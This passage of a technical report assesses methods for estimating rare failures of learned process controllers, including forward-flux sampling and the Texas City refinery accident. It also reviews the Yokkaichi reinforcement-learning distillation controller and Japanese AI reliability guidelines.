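Importance sampling also becomes unstable when every minute has its own disturbance. If each of 300 one-minute disturbances raises the weight by 5%, the final weight is $1.05^{300}$, or more than two million, and a few runs determine the whole result. Lee and colleagues mention importance sampling only briefly, crediting it with speeding up the discovery of rare events but objecting that it makes no use of how a failure develops step by step.

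### Counting in stages

Forward-flux sampling does use those steps, without changing the probabilities of the disturbances. Researchers in molecular simulation developed it for events that take a very long time to begin but then happen very quickly, such as the first appearance of a crystal in a liquid. Sudarshan, Seider and colleagues (2021) applied it to a chemical process in *Understanding Rare Safety and Reliability Events Using Forward-Flux Sampling*, as far as they knew for the first time.

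Their process, like the one in the later study by Seider and colleagues, is a stirred tank with a noisy feed. It is much hotter than the running example. When the average residence time (how long material spends in the tank) is between 0.47 and 0.56 minutes, the same settings allow two states, a hot one at around 800 K and a cold one in which little of the feed reacts. The noise occasionally moves the tank from the hot state to the cold one.

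The rare event in this study is therefore the loss of the hot, high-conversion state, not thermal runaway. This loss can still matter for safety. *Predicting Alarm And Safety System Performance Using Simulation* (Moskowitz, 2016), an earlier study of a similar reactor, notes that a plant would probably shut down after such a change, and that a sudden return to the hot state could overshoot dangerously.

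The calculation goes as follows.

1. Simulate the hot state and count how often the temperature falls through 650 K. Dividing by the time spent in the hot state gives the flux $r_1$. Save the temperature and concentration at each crossing. Sudarshan and colleagues collected about 100 crossings from about ten runs.
2. Pick saved crossings at random, restart the simulation from them with fresh noise, and record the share $p_1$ that reach 580 K within about ten minutes. Save those new crossings too.
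3. Repeat from 580 to 510 K, from 510 to 440 K, and from 440 to 370 K, which is well inside the cold state.
4. Multiply the results to get the rate of transitions:

$$k = r_1 \times p_1 \times p_2 \times p_3 \times p_4$$

The first interface is two standard deviations below the usual temperature in the hot state, and the others are 70 K apart. The method saves time because no stage has to run until the whole event occurs. A transition takes about 13 minutes once it starts, but it can take hours or weeks to start.

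Sudarshan and colleagues checked the results against brute-force simulations of about 100 complete waits and transitions at each residence time. The table gives the results without a controller, converted from rates per minute into average waits.

| Residence time | Flux through 650 K, per minute | Chance of going on to 370 K | Average wait, forward-flux | Average wait, brute force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
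| 0.50 min | 0.0612 | 0.0546 | 5 hours | 6 hours |
| 0.51 min | 0.0295 | 0.0279 | 20 hours | 21 hours |
| 0.52 min | 0.0200 | 0.0095 | 3.7 days | 3.4 days |
| 0.53 min | 0.0089 | 0.0034 | 23 days | Too slow to compute |

Forward-flux sampling and brute-force simulation agree to within about 20% wherever both finished. According to Sudarshan and colleagues, forward-flux sampling cut the time needed to discover these transitions from weeks to a few minutes. The published figures make this speedup plausible. At a residence time of 0.53 minutes, observing 100 transitions by brute force would take more than six years of simulated operation, while collecting 100 first crossings and then making 400 short runs for forward-flux sampling would take about ten days.

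If about a quarter of 100 runs succeed at each stage, the final failure rate would have an error of roughly a third from chance alone. That is accurate enough to distinguish one failure every ten years from one every 100 years, which is most of what a plant owner needs.

An event every 23 days is not rare by the standards of process safety, though. Estimating the rate of an event that happens once in ten years, about 160 times rarer, would take around eight interfaces instead of four for the same reactor, if each step stayed about as likely as before. The extra computing would be modest, but brute-force simulation could no longer be used to check the answer.

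A small error in a simulator could make even a careful count of rare failures badly wrong. In the table, lengthening the residence time by 6%, from 0.50 to 0.53 minutes, made the event about 110 times rarer.

Sudarshan and colleagues then added a controller that used a fixed rule, with no learning, to set the cooling-water flow in proportion to the temperature error. They tried gains of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.1, where a higher gain means a stronger response. Higher gains made losses of the hot state rarer and returns from the cold state more frequent. At 0.1, no run got from 440 to 370 K, so they moved the last interface to 390 K and added more in between. At that gain, the balance between losses and returns also began to depend strongly on the amount of noise, which they had not expected. If changing one constant can have an unexpected effect, engineers should expect more such effects from a trained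 network.

### Transition path sampling and a hotter failure

Moskowitz's earlier work used transition path sampling, another method from molecular simulation. It starts from one complete failure, which engineers can cause deliberately. Moskowitz did this in his reactor by holding the noise at an extreme value for an hour. The program then picks a random moment in that failure, changes the state and the noise slightly, and simulates forwards to the end and backwards to the beginning. If the new path also runs from normal operation to failure, the program always accepts it when it is more likely than the old one. When it is less likely, the program accepts it with a probability equal to its likelihood divided by that of the old path. Repeating this thousands of times gives a collection of realistic failures.

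Moskowitz applied the sampling method to an air-separation plant with 480 state variables, conventional PID controllers and randomly changing demand for its five products. The failure was too much nitrogen in the argon. The 5,000 sampled paths fell into two groups, one with high demand for liquid oxygen and one with high demand for liquid argon, and the sampling never moved between them. In the reactor it did move between two groups, but Moskowitz acknowledged that there might be a third, too far away to reach. Engineers who start from one known failure may therefore find only similar ones, so they should start from several very different failures.

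The equations become unstable when simulated backwards, so he had to solve an optimisation problem for each path instead, which often took well over 90% of the computing time. He suggested forward-flux sampling as a next step because it only runs forwards. Sudarshan and colleagues also argue that transition path sampling often produces paths that are too similar, fixes their duration in advance and is hard to use for calculating rates. They did not time it against forward-flux sampling.

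In *Path-Sampling and Machine Learning for Rare Abnormal Events*, Sudarshan, Seider and colleagues study a polystyrene reactor under PID control. Unlike the 2021 reactor, it can fail by getting too hot. It runs in a middle state that is unstable without control, and noise in the feed can push it into a hot region, which they call unsafe, or a cold one, which they call unreliable. They chose the controller settings and the amount of noise partly to make such shifts happen, so we can infer little about real polystyrene plants from how often the shifts occur.

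This study used a branched version of forward-flux sampling, which starts several runs from every saved crossing. The method works back from the last interface to calculate each saved state's probability of reaching the unsafe region. Sudarshan and colleagues trained a model to predict that probability from current readings and used it to trigger alarms, for example at 20, 40 and 80%. Each alarm reduced the flow of the chemical that starts the reaction. In 100 simulations with three alarm levels on each side, the reactor never reached the unsafe region, compared with twice when there were two levels, but that difference could easily be chance. The result was clearer in larger batches, where adjusting the flow of raw material instead reduced entries into the unsafe region by about 77%. In all these tests, the response to an alarm was automatic and immediate, which a plant can't expect of its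 operators.

### What a learned controller would change

None of these counts involved a learned controller. For the example reactor, engineers could place interfaces at 83, 86, 89, 92 and 95 °C and count how often the tank reaches the shutdown limit under the network's control. The saved states at 95 °C would also show how fast the tank was warming and how much unreacted material it held, which they need to know to divide trips into kinds.

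The first difference to handle would be the controller's memory. In the 2021 study, the controller's output depended only on the current temperature, so the simulator could restart it without its history. A recurrent network, or one that reads the last ten measurements, needs that history. If the simulator restarts it with a blank memory, the network will act as if it had just been switched on, and the estimated probabilities will be wrong. Saving the memory at each crossing solves this, and if the software doesn't expose it, replaying the random seeds should also work. Memory is a worse problem for transition path sampling, because many different pasts can leave a network with the same memory, so nobody can reliably run it backwards. Similarly, Moskowitz could not include operators' random response times in a backward simulation.

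A controller that reads more sensors is also harder to test in simulation. A network that reads a feed meter can respond to errors in that meter, unlike a proportional controller that reads only one temperature. Engineers would need a realistic model of the noise and drift in every sensor the network uses, including how errors in different sensors are correlated. The count would miss failures caused by any error they left out. Adaptive stress testing already has to choose 1,500 numbers to set five disturbances a minute for five hours, and sensor errors would add more.

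The hardest decision is probably which progress variable to use, since this quantity defines the interfaces. The polystyrene study recommends a variable that shows a deviation sooner than the others and that the noise does not disturb directly. Temperature suited the 2021 reactor well because it changed about half a minute before the concentration did, even though the noise entered through the concentration.

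In the example reactor, temperature could be badly misleading. During the six weeks of impure feed described earlier, the tank stayed at 80 °C while unreacted material built up. Suppose the tank passes 83 °C 1,000 times a year. If one crossing in 10,000 happens with a lot of unreacted material present, and those crossings nearly always lead to a trip, the true rate from this cause is about 0.1 trips a year. But a sample of 100 crossings has only a 1% chance of including one of them. Without one, the calculation counts only ordinary upsets and might report 0.001 trips a year, too low by a factor of 100.

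A better progress variable would be the temperature the tank would reach if everything unreacted in it reacted at once without cooling. With the earlier figures, 0.1 mol/L of unreacted material could warm the tank by about 5 degrees and 0.5 mol/L by about 24. The variable would therefore be 85 °C in normal operation and rise to 104 °C over the six weeks, while the thermometer stayed at 80 °C. A simulator can calculate it at every step if its model includes the impurity. Differential stress testing could help engineers choose such a variable, because the failures it finds would show which quantities changed long before the temperature did.

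Sudden faults need separate treatment. Forward-flux sampling is efficient when many small disturbances add up, but a coolant pump that fails once in five years stops in a single step, so the simulation would have to cover about five years of plant operation to include one failure. Engineers should start those runs with the pump already stopped, estimate the chance that the network then causes a dangerous upset, and multiply it by the frequency of the fault. If the network caused a dangerous upset after 3% of coolant failures, and there were 0.2 failures a year, this fault would add 0.006 upsets a year to the count.

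## Where do continuous processes differ from traffic enough to break the method?

Counting failures in a simulator works only if each run starts from a realistic state, includes everything that affects the outcome and follows the same physics as the real system. Developers can usually meet these conditions closely enough when simulating one car cutting in front of another. In a continuous process, any of them can fail. For example, road-style scenarios would have missed the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005 for several separate reasons.

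### An upset that began eleven hours earlier

Scenario-based testing assumes that a short period can be tested on its own. To simulate ten seconds on a motorway, a developer needs the speeds and positions of a few vehicles. What those vehicles were doing an hour earlier makes almost no difference.

The accident at Texas City happened while operators were restarting a 52-metre distillation tower after maintenance. According to the US Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), the night shift began filling the tower at 2:15 a.m. and stopped when the level instrument read 99%. The day shift resumed filling at 9:51 a.m. with the outlet valve closed, and for about three hours liquid flowed in while almost none flowed out. The instrument covered only a 1.5-metre span near the bottom. Once the instrument was submerged, its reading depended on the liquid's density,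 so the reading gradually fell as the tower warmed.

| Time | Instrument reading | Level the reading implied | Actual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 2.6 m | 20 m |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 2.6 m | 30 m |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 2.4 m | 43 m |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 2.4 m | 48 m |

By 1:04 p.m. more liquid was leaving the tower than entering it, but the tower overflowed ten minutes later. Relief valves discharged the liquid into a drum with an open stack, and at 1:20 p.m. the vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

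If an engineer had started a ten-minute test from the control-room readings at 1:04 p.m., the simulated tower would have held 2.4 metres of liquid, with the level falling, and almost any controller would have passed. The real tower held 20 times as much, because of decisions dating back to the middle of the night.

The scenario format can survive this, but finding the right starting state becomes most of the work. How far back an engineer has to go depends on how long each effect lasts. The example reactor holds 5 m³ and receives 10 m³ of feed an hour. In a well-stirred tank of that size, the share of an old batch of feed that remains after $t$ hours is

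$$e^{-t/0.5}$$

which is 37% after half an hour and less than 2% after two hours. Engineers can therefore treat two brief feed upsets several hours apart as separate tests, provided the temperatures have settled too. Deposits on the jacket wall are different, because they stay until someone cleans it.

Engineers can repair the method by simulating the plant's history before each test begins. At 1,000 times real speed, a day of history takes about a minute and a half and six weeks take an hour, so they would save the resulting states and reuse them. They should also end each test when the plant has settled, instead of after a fixed time. These changes recover most of what the method loses, but only for histories that someone thought to simulate. CSB notes that the Texas City procedures covered only a continuous startup. A list of histories based on those procedures would have left out a startup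 that one shift began and another resumed.

### Shared heat, material and cooling water

Opening the outlet valve helped cause the overflow at Texas City, even though it was the obvious response to an overfull tower. The hot liquid leaving the bottom warmed the incoming feed through a heat exchanger, and CSB found that the warmer feed rapidly heated the part of the tower above the feed inlet. The liquid expanded, and vapour bubbles that had been condensing in the colder liquid began to accumulate. The level kept rising although the amount of material in the tower had started to fall. A test of the tower alone, with the feed at a fixed temperature, would have scored opening the valve as correct.

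Road testing assumes that a developer can isolate the tested car and the road users near it from the rest of traffic. An expert quoted in Autonomous Vehicle International says the industry still needs to understand which parts it can test separately. In a plant, isolating one part is inherently difficult because pipes connect it to others.

Borghesan and colleagues list factors that make a plant complex to automate. Several are forms of coupling: recycle streams that return material to an earlier unit, heat exchange between units, shared supplies such as steam, and small or missing buffer tanks. Others are frequent product changes and variable feedstock. They consider these factors more important than the number of units and variables, so a small plant with a large recycle stream could be harder to test than a large plant without one.

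Recycle makes effects last longer as well as spreading them. Suppose a separator downstream of the reactor returns some of the liquid, and with it 95% of a certain impurity, while the total flow through the tank stays the same. The impurity then builds up to

$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.95} = 20$$

times the level it would reach without the recycle, and takes about 40 hours to settle instead of two. An engineer who disconnected the recycle and tested the reactor for two hours would see about a twentieth of the eventual impurity.

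Shared utilities cause a different error, in the estimated frequency of simultaneous upsets. Suppose two reactors draw on a cooling-water supply of 120 m³/h. Each normally uses 40 m³/h and needs 70 m³/h during an upset. One upset brings the total to 110 m³/h, so each controller passes its own test. Two upsets at once require 140 m³/h, more than the supply can deliver. If each reactor has one upset a year lasting an hour, and the upsets are independent, they overlap about once in 4,400 years. If one upset in ten has a cause that affects both reactors, such as a dip in the power supply, they overlap about once in ten years.

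The road method, which estimates the risk of each scenario and adds up the results, would miss the risk from a double upset unless that upset were listed as its own scenario. A test of a single unit can still find failures, but a pass shows only that the controller copes with the feed, water and steam conditions the engineers fixed at the unit's boundary.

As one remedy, Borghesan and colleagues suggest changing the plant by adding buffer storage or a spare unit, although they expect a penalty, because most plants are tightly coupled to save money. If the reactor's feed first passed through a well-mixed 20 m³ tank, a ten-minute spike in concentration would reach the reactor at about 8% of its original size. Engineers could then reasonably test the units on either side of the tank separately for short disturbances. The tank would do little against a change lasting a day, and nothing against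 a shortage of cooling water. It would also add 20 m³ of possibly hazardous liquid to the site. Where buffers are impractical, engineers have to simulate the coupled units together.

### Test results that expire

A car's test result applies to a particular software version. Tyres, brakes and cameras wear, but the largest changes to the driving system come from software updates. The manufacturer decides when to release an update and can rerun its test scenarios first.

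A plant changes even without a new software release. Borghesan and colleagues describe modifications, expansions and changes of technology throughout a plant's operating life, in addition to ordinary wear, and conclude that engineers have to adapt the automation regularly. The neural network controlling the reactor could keep the same weights for five years while the evidence for its safety went out of date.

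The tower at Texas City shows how much a plant can differ from its drawings. Residue had made the sight glass, a window for checking the level by eye, unreadable for years. Supervisors knew that the level transmitter needed repair and planned to fix it after the startup. Operators had twice found that a pressure valve did not move. CSB also reports that a supervisor stopped the alarm checks for lack of time and then initialled them as complete. Tests on a simulator with working instruments would not have reproduced these conditions.

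Engineers can deal with gradual ageing by testing the controller across the range of ageing the ODD permits. Suppose the smallest margin in the loss-of-cooling test is 4 degrees with a clean jacket wall and 2.5 degrees with the wall at 90% of its clean heat transfer. A straight line through these points gives a margin of 1 degree at 80%, the limit of the ODD. If the wall loses 0.2 percentage points a day, a clean wall reaches that limit in 100 days. But the straight line overestimates the margin if the coolant valve reaches its full opening before the wall gets to 80%, because the margin then shrinks faster, so it is safer to run the test at 80% as well.

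A fresh catalyst speeds up the reaction, so the worst case may be new catalyst behind a dirty wall rather than the oldest equipment. This would happen if staff replaced the catalyst without cleaning the wall.

Modifications are harder because nobody can test them years ahead. Plants already have a procedure called management of change, in which staff review the hazards of a proposed modification before making it. The owner could add a step that lists which controller tests the change invalidates. A new pump, for example, might invalidate only the tests that involve coolant flow. Carmakers do something similar after an update, but a plant's staff have to notice that something has changed. CSB found that BP did not effectively assess changes in people, policies and organisation at Texas City, and some of those changes would affect a controller's safety too.

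Borghesan and colleagues expect highly autonomous systems to adapt themselves as the plant ages. If a controller retrains itself, the tests run before then no longer cover it. As a compromise, engineers could retrain it at fixed intervals and repeat the tests each time, as they would for a vehicle update.

### What a simulator has to prove

Operators will not overheat a production reactor to test a network, so most of these tests depend on a simulator. Carmakers also depend on simulators, and the UN driving rules require them to justify doing so.

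Two weeks before the June 2026 vote, a proposed amendment specified that manufacturers must document the scope of each toolchain (the linked programs that produce a simulated result) and identify its limitations, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

London explains in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* that the draft rules set no fixed level of realism for simulations. A simulation's quality must be in proportion to the risk, and the manufacturer must estimate numerical errors and explain any differences between simulated and real results. London works for rFpro, which sells driving simulators and benefits from such rules. Detailed guidance for applying them is still a draft and may be adopted in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

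UN Regulation No. 171, an older regulation on driver assistance (available on EUR-Lex), gives a better idea of what such evidence looks like. Its annex on simulation consists mostly of recommendations built around five properties. The last column of the table applies these properties to the reactor.

| Property | Meaning in the annex | Question for the reactor's simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What the simulation can do, and the associated risks | Can it represent deposits, impurities and a stopped stirrer? |
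| Accuracy | How well it reproduces the target data | Does it match temperature swings in the plant's records? |
| Correctness | How sound its data and algorithms are | Does it still conserve energy when the temperature climbs fast? |
| Usability | The training, experience and procedures behind its use | Would its users notice a result from outside its valid range? |
| Fitness for purpose | How well it suits the assessment | Is it accurate near 95 °C, where a test passes or fails? |

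The annex also recommends that manufacturers list the scenarios used to check the simulator, with their parameter limits. The selection should give confidence that the simulator will behave the same way in scenarios outside the list. Manufacturers should search for input combinations that make the simulator unstable or unrealistic, estimate how uncertainty in the inputs affects the results, and add safety margins that reflect that uncertainty. A plant owner could adopt almost all of this as written.

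This requirement is hard to meet. In 2022 Borghesan and colleagues wrote that the simulation packages in wide use had "very limited capabilities" for abnormal operation, such as machinery switching off or operators diverting a flow, and that even a plant's ordinary dynamics are sometimes impossible to model accurately. Research has not obviously advanced since then, as the 2026 stress tests described earlier still used the 1993 Tennessee Eastman benchmark. Commercial packages may well have improved, so an owner should check the particular package and ask its vendor for comparisons of its simulations with real upsets.

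Road simulators also have gaps, and Autonomous Vehicle International mentions complex road layouts, traffic behaviour, weather and sensor models. But a carmaker can check many simulated scenarios by repeating them on a test track with a dummy vehicle. A production reactor has no equivalent of the test track, and its records come mostly from the conditions that matter least for safety testing.

For example, suppose the reaction rate doubles with every 10 °C of warming in one model and with every 8 °C in another. If both match the plant at 80 °C, their predicted rates differ by less than 2% at 81 °C, a difference that would be hard to detect in ordinary records. At 95 °C, the second model's rate is 30% higher. Counts of rare failures are very sensitive to small errors in a simulator, so this difference could easily ruin an estimate of how often the tank reaches its limit.

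The European Commission proposed in April 2026 that virtual confirmatory tests, the checks an assessor runs on the manufacturer's claims, should stay within the toolchain's scope and capability (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, 2026). If engineers have checked the reactor simulator only between 79 and 81 °C, a strict reading of this rule would exclude nearly every dangerous scenario from these tests.

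Engineers can widen the range with laboratory measurements of the heat released at higher temperatures and records from past trips. They can also run each scenario with both versions of the reaction rate and report the worse result. This follows the annex, which recommends comparing different modelling approaches where possible.

The Texas City investigation suggests that abnormal events can be simulated once someone knows what to simulate. CSB's investigators modelled the overfill using a simplified composition for the liquid and measurements of its boiling point, but they already knew how the accident had ended. Simulator validity is probably the difference between plants and roads that weakens the method most, because it affects every estimate for conditions that the plant has never safely reached.

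### People who act during the upset

The simulator for a fully automated car has to model other road users but not a driver. In a plant, operators work on the same equipment as the controller, often during an upset.

At Texas City, the operators vented the tower by hand when the pressure rose, reduced the fuel to the furnace, and opened the outlet valve in steps over about 15 minutes. Throughout, they were mistaken about what was in the tower. The operator who had filled it left before the day operator arrived, and the control-room log read "Brought in some raff to unit, to pack raff with" (raff is short for raffinate, the liquid feed). The day operator thought this meant that only the tower had been filled, but the night shift had also filled the pipes and heat exchangers.

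The CSB examined 19 startups over five years and found that most had deviated from the written procedure, so a model that assumed operators followed it would have been wrong most of the time. The procedure allowed the liquid returning to the tower from the furnace to warm by at most 28 degrees Celsius an hour, but in the majority of startups it warmed by more than 56. On the day of the accident it warmed by about 41 degrees an hour, more slowly than in many startups that had ended safely.

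Carmakers study human behaviour with driver-in-the-loop tests, in which a person sits in a driving simulator. Plants can do the same with operators in a simulated control room, but plant upsets last much longer than road scenarios. Two hundred road scenarios of ten seconds each take just over half an hour, without breaks or resets. Two hundred plant upsets of six hours each take 1,200 hours, or 150 eight-hour shifts. Running the simulator 1,000 times faster would not solve this, because the operator could not keep up.

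Borghesan and colleagues point out that human decisions also complicate testing when a plant is only partly automated. If a network runs the reactor and people run the distillation column after it, a realistic test has to include both the network and the people.

Engineers will therefore have to use a simple model of the operator for most runs. For the loss of cooling, the model might do nothing, reduce the feed, stop the feed or take manual control of the coolant valve. If each of the three actions can happen after four possible delays, every upset has 13 versions, including the one where the operator does nothing. Engineers can use control-system logs to find how often operators chose each action. The model should receive only the instrument readings and alarms, not the true state of the simulated plant. An operator model given the true liquid level in the tower, 48 metres, would have prevented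 the accident in every run.

This recovers only part of the loss. The usual one-in-ten failure rate for operators covers failing to take the right action in time, but not confidently taking a wrong one, such as closing a valve because of a misunderstood instruction. Logs are also weakest for rare emergencies. The limited hours with real operators should go to those cases, including some where the control room has been given false information. They should also include tired operators if the plant allows schedules that cause fatigue. The CSB concluded that the Texas City crew were probably fatigued after at least 29 consecutive days of 12-hour shifts.

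### Where a plant is easier to test than a road

Matter does not disappear in a pipe, and at Texas City that fact alone could have exposed the overfill. Feed was entering the tower at about 20,000 barrels a day. The outflow meter wrongly showed about 4,100 barrels a day leaving, although the valve was closed. Even with that error, the two meters implied that

$$(20{,}000 - 4{,}100) \times \frac{3}{24} \approx 2{,}000$$

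barrels had accumulated in three hours, while the level instrument showed a slight fall. Simple software could have raised an alarm about the contradiction. CSB found that the control display gave operators too little information about the imbalance. One screen showed the product leaving the unit but not the feed entering it.

Conservation laws can also limit what a simulator has to get right. In the three-minute loss of cooling, the reaction rate is uncertain, but the amount of reactant is not. The tank starts with 500 mol of unreacted material, and the feed adds 1,000 mol in three minutes. If all of it reacts, at 95 kJ per mole, the heat released is

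$$1{,}500 \times 95 = 142{,}500 \text{ kJ}$$

which can warm the tank by about 14 degrees, to 94 °C. The tank therefore cannot reach the 95 °C shutdown limit in that time, however wrong the assumed reaction rate may be. The argument requires that the feed is no hotter than the tank and that no other reaction starts. It also requires that the starting amount is right. After six weeks of impure feed the tank would hold 2,500 mol, and the same sum would give 113 °C. Still, nothing comparable exists for a motorway, where no conservation law determines when another driver will change lane.

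A plant's instruments also make simulation easier, because they stay in the same place for years and most report a single number. A simulator can produce a temperature reading with some noise and drift far more easily than a convincing camera image of a pedestrian in fog. But a fixed instrument can be in the wrong place. The level transmitter at Texas City covered about 3% of the tower's height.

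Many inputs also have hard limits, such as a fully open valve or a pump's maximum flow. If the reactor's feed pump can deliver at most 15 m³/h, engineers can use that figure in the heat calculation and get 99 °C instead of 94 °C. They would then know that a loss of cooling at full feed needs a proper simulation. Composition is the main exception, since no valve limits what is dissolved in the feed.

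Finally, an automated car shares the road with many strangers who react to it and may brake, swerve or wave it through. Rain, feed concentration and cooling-water temperature affect a reactor but do not respond to its controller. Operators and the controllers of neighbouring units do respond, but there are few of them, and the owner knows who and what they are.

For a plant with little recycle, good instruments and generous buffers, these advantages may well outweigh the difficulties. Borghesan and colleagues think simple plants can already run unattended for long periods, and they mention subsea processing plants in the North Sea that run in much this way. They give an air-separation unit as an example simple enough to automate to that level, and a pulp and paper mill as one that is too complex.

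## Has anyone tested or certified a learned process controller this way?

Since 2022, a learned controller supplied by Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, has run part of a butadiene plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. The plant belonged to the chemical company JSR when the trial began and now belongs to ENEOS Materials. The companies tested the controller in careful stages, but their published accounts, nearly all of which come through Yokogawa, contain no scenario catalogue, coverage figure or estimated failure rate.

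### Two valves on a distillation column

The column separates butadiene from hydrocarbons that boil at almost the same temperature. Its heat comes from steam and from waste heat, which varies. The liquid level in the column has to stay near a set value to protect the product's quality, but rain or snow can disturb it by suddenly changing the air temperature. Conventional control had not handled these disturbances well enough. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article produced with Yokogawa's support, operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes.

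Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, told Yokogawa's 2026 user conference that the team had avoided processes where PID loops or model-based control already worked well. By that rule, the example reactor's cooling loops would have been a poor place to start. The column's slow pace also helped, because staff who are used to acting every 15 minutes have time to notice a bad valve movement. The example reactor would reach its shutdown limit about five minutes after a complete loss of cooling.

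Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed the reinforcement-learning method in 2018. Before the trial, Yokogawa had tried it on a training rig with three water tanks and on a simulated vinyl acetate plant. For the column, engineers built a simulator and let the software learn by trial and error. It needed only about 30 learning trials, according to *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*, a Chemical Processing article by a Yokogawa vice president. Training was therefore quick, but we can't tell from the number of trials how many different upsets the simulator contained.

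### From advice to direct control

In a joint announcement with JSR, Yokogawa (2022) lists the checks that followed. Engineers ran the controller on past plant data, including periods when problems had occurred, and looked at whether it was stable and what it would have done. They then ran it on live data and asked whether experienced operators were satisfied with its instructions. If the engineers could not explain its behaviour, or the energy saving was unclear, they retrained it.

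Recorded data have the same weakness as shadow mode, because the column responded to the operators' valve settings, not the controller's. The next stage partly solved this. For six months, operators reviewed the controller's recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the control system, so the real column responded to them. But this stage did not show how the column would have responded to the recommendations they rejected, which may have been the most informative. The published accounts do not give the number of rejections.

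The controller moved the valves itself only after that. Rule-based limits restricted its output, the plant's existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could switch it off. Sakura said the AI was "never the only safety barrier". The companies had also planned how to respond if it malfunctioned.

It ran for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. The project's definition of success required at least 30 days entirely under AI control before a scheduled shutdown. That is a reasonable target for showing that a controller works, but as a safety test, 35 days can rule out only very high failure rates.

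Yokogawa reported that all the product met its specification and that the controller needed basically no human intervention. In Yokogawa's undated case study *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalled that operators phoned several times during the trial to ask whether they could stop the AI, which was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. According to Sakura, nobody took over manually.

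### What four years of use can show

After the shutdown, the plant installed a revised version in April 2022. It controlled the column for most of the following year, and Yokogawa (2023) announced its formal adoption in March 2023. Sakura reported in 2026 that the technology had been in routine use for more than four years without problems caused by the model. In the first year, the controller handled seasonal temperature changes of about 40 °C and daily changes in the feed, which the winter trial could not have tested. It used about 40% less steam than manual control.

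This is real evidence that a learned controller can be useful in a chemical plant, but it is weaker evidence about rare failures. If the controller had run continuously and unchanged for four years without a dangerous failure, the earlier rule for a clean run would give an upper limit of 0.75 dangerous failures a year. That is over seven times the 0.1 a year usually assumed for an ordinary control loop.

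Even the limit of 0.75 is generous, because the controller has changed. The 35-day trial tested the version from before April 2022, and the undated case study describes staff working on another new model. "No model-related problems" may also not mean "no dangerous upsets". It would be more useful to know how often the column reached an alarm or triggered an interlock under the AI and under manual control, but the companies' accounts don't include these counts. They also don't report how close the column came to its limits while it was saving steam.

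Staff say they can stop the AI and return to normal operation, which for this column meant people adjusting two valves every 15 minutes. After four years, some operators may have had little practice at this, so the fallback deserves more attention than it gets. The plant could schedule periods of manual control or train operators on the simulator used to train the AI.

Yokogawa says the controller can handle situations it has not met before "to a certain extent". An ODD would define that extent. Hiroaki Kanokogi, one of the method's inventors, told Hydrocarbon Processing's *Online Exclusive Technical Q&A* that staff still have to monitor the plant from the control room, as they do with conventional control.

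### A Japanese guideline with a coverage requirement

The closest thing to a formal assessment of the column's controller predates the trial. In March 2021, three Japanese ministries published the second edition of their *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, 2021). They wrote it partly because plant owners did not know how to judge AI products. One owner told them it would trust AI only with non-critical equipment, which it said might not need maintenance at all.

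Under this method, a company first describes what the plant as a whole must achieve. It then sets requirements for the learned part of the software and grades them, with four possible levels for avoiding risk and three for performance. Those grades determine how demanding the development process has to be, on a scale from 1 to 3. The process has eight aspects, including data coverage.

In the guidelines' example of software that detects early signs of a fault, the lowest level of coverage requires thorough sampling of normal operation but no data from abnormal operation. This is nearly the reverse of scenario-based testing for automated driving. It makes some sense for a fault detector, which mainly has to recognise that conditions are no longer normal. But a controller has to act in abnormal conditions, so the same coverage would provide little evidence of its safety.

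The Fire and Disaster Management Agency's *Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability* states that the second edition adds seven worked examples and clarifies how AI testing relates to the hazard reviews that plants already carry out.

Two of these examples concern plant operation, and both appear in the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes' *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021). One is a distillation system from Yokogawa and JSR, apparently the Yokkaichi project at an earlier stage. Engineers trained it on a simulator and tested it on a year of plant data. At that point it only advised operators, who made the final decision. The guidelines take into account how far people can prevent harm from a wrong output, so the move to direct control would have called for a new assessment. Managers from both companies had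 served on the committee that drew up the guidelines, so the guidelines were not entirely independent of the project.

The other example comes from the oil company ENEOS and the AI company Preferred Networks. Their system predicts how the plant will respond and sends its chosen settings directly to the plant. It is required to report when it is outside the range of its training, which is very like detecting an ODD exit. The developers also have to limit how often it mistakes unfamiliar conditions for familiar ones.

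A carmaker would recognise parts of both projects.

| Part of the automotive method | Yokogawa and JSR, now ENEOS Materials | ENEOS and Preferred Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Stated domain | Limits on the controller's output, but no published list of permitted feeds, weather or equipment conditions | Limits on the output, and a warning outside the trained range |
| Scenario set | Simulator training, a year of plant data and past problems, with no published catalogue | Past process data and a simulator, with no published catalogue |
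| Coverage figure | None published | None published |
| Estimate of unknown risk | None published | None published, though the missed-warning rate has to stay below a set level |
| Monitoring in service | Control-room staff, alarms and data analysis that led to a revised model | Operators, with the number of alarms as a performance measure |

The table may understate what was done at each site, because the ministries publish fuller records of the assessments separately and companies rarely publish all their tests. On the published evidence, neither project used the whole automotive chain. Operators of other plants may have gone further without making it public.

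### What the standards allow

None of these accounts mentions an independent certificate for a learned controller. At Yokkaichi, the plant's owner, JSR, evaluated the system's safety, which is normal but is not outside approval. A certifier would also have had few standards to apply.

The main international document on AI in safety functions is ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report that gives information but sets no requirements. *AI and Functional safety* (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024), a presentation to safety engineers, describes the report's suggested arrangement. A supervisor, either a person or software, compares the AI's output with a safe range. Separate logic can restrict the output, and a switch can transfer control to a simpler backup that does little more than reach a safe state.

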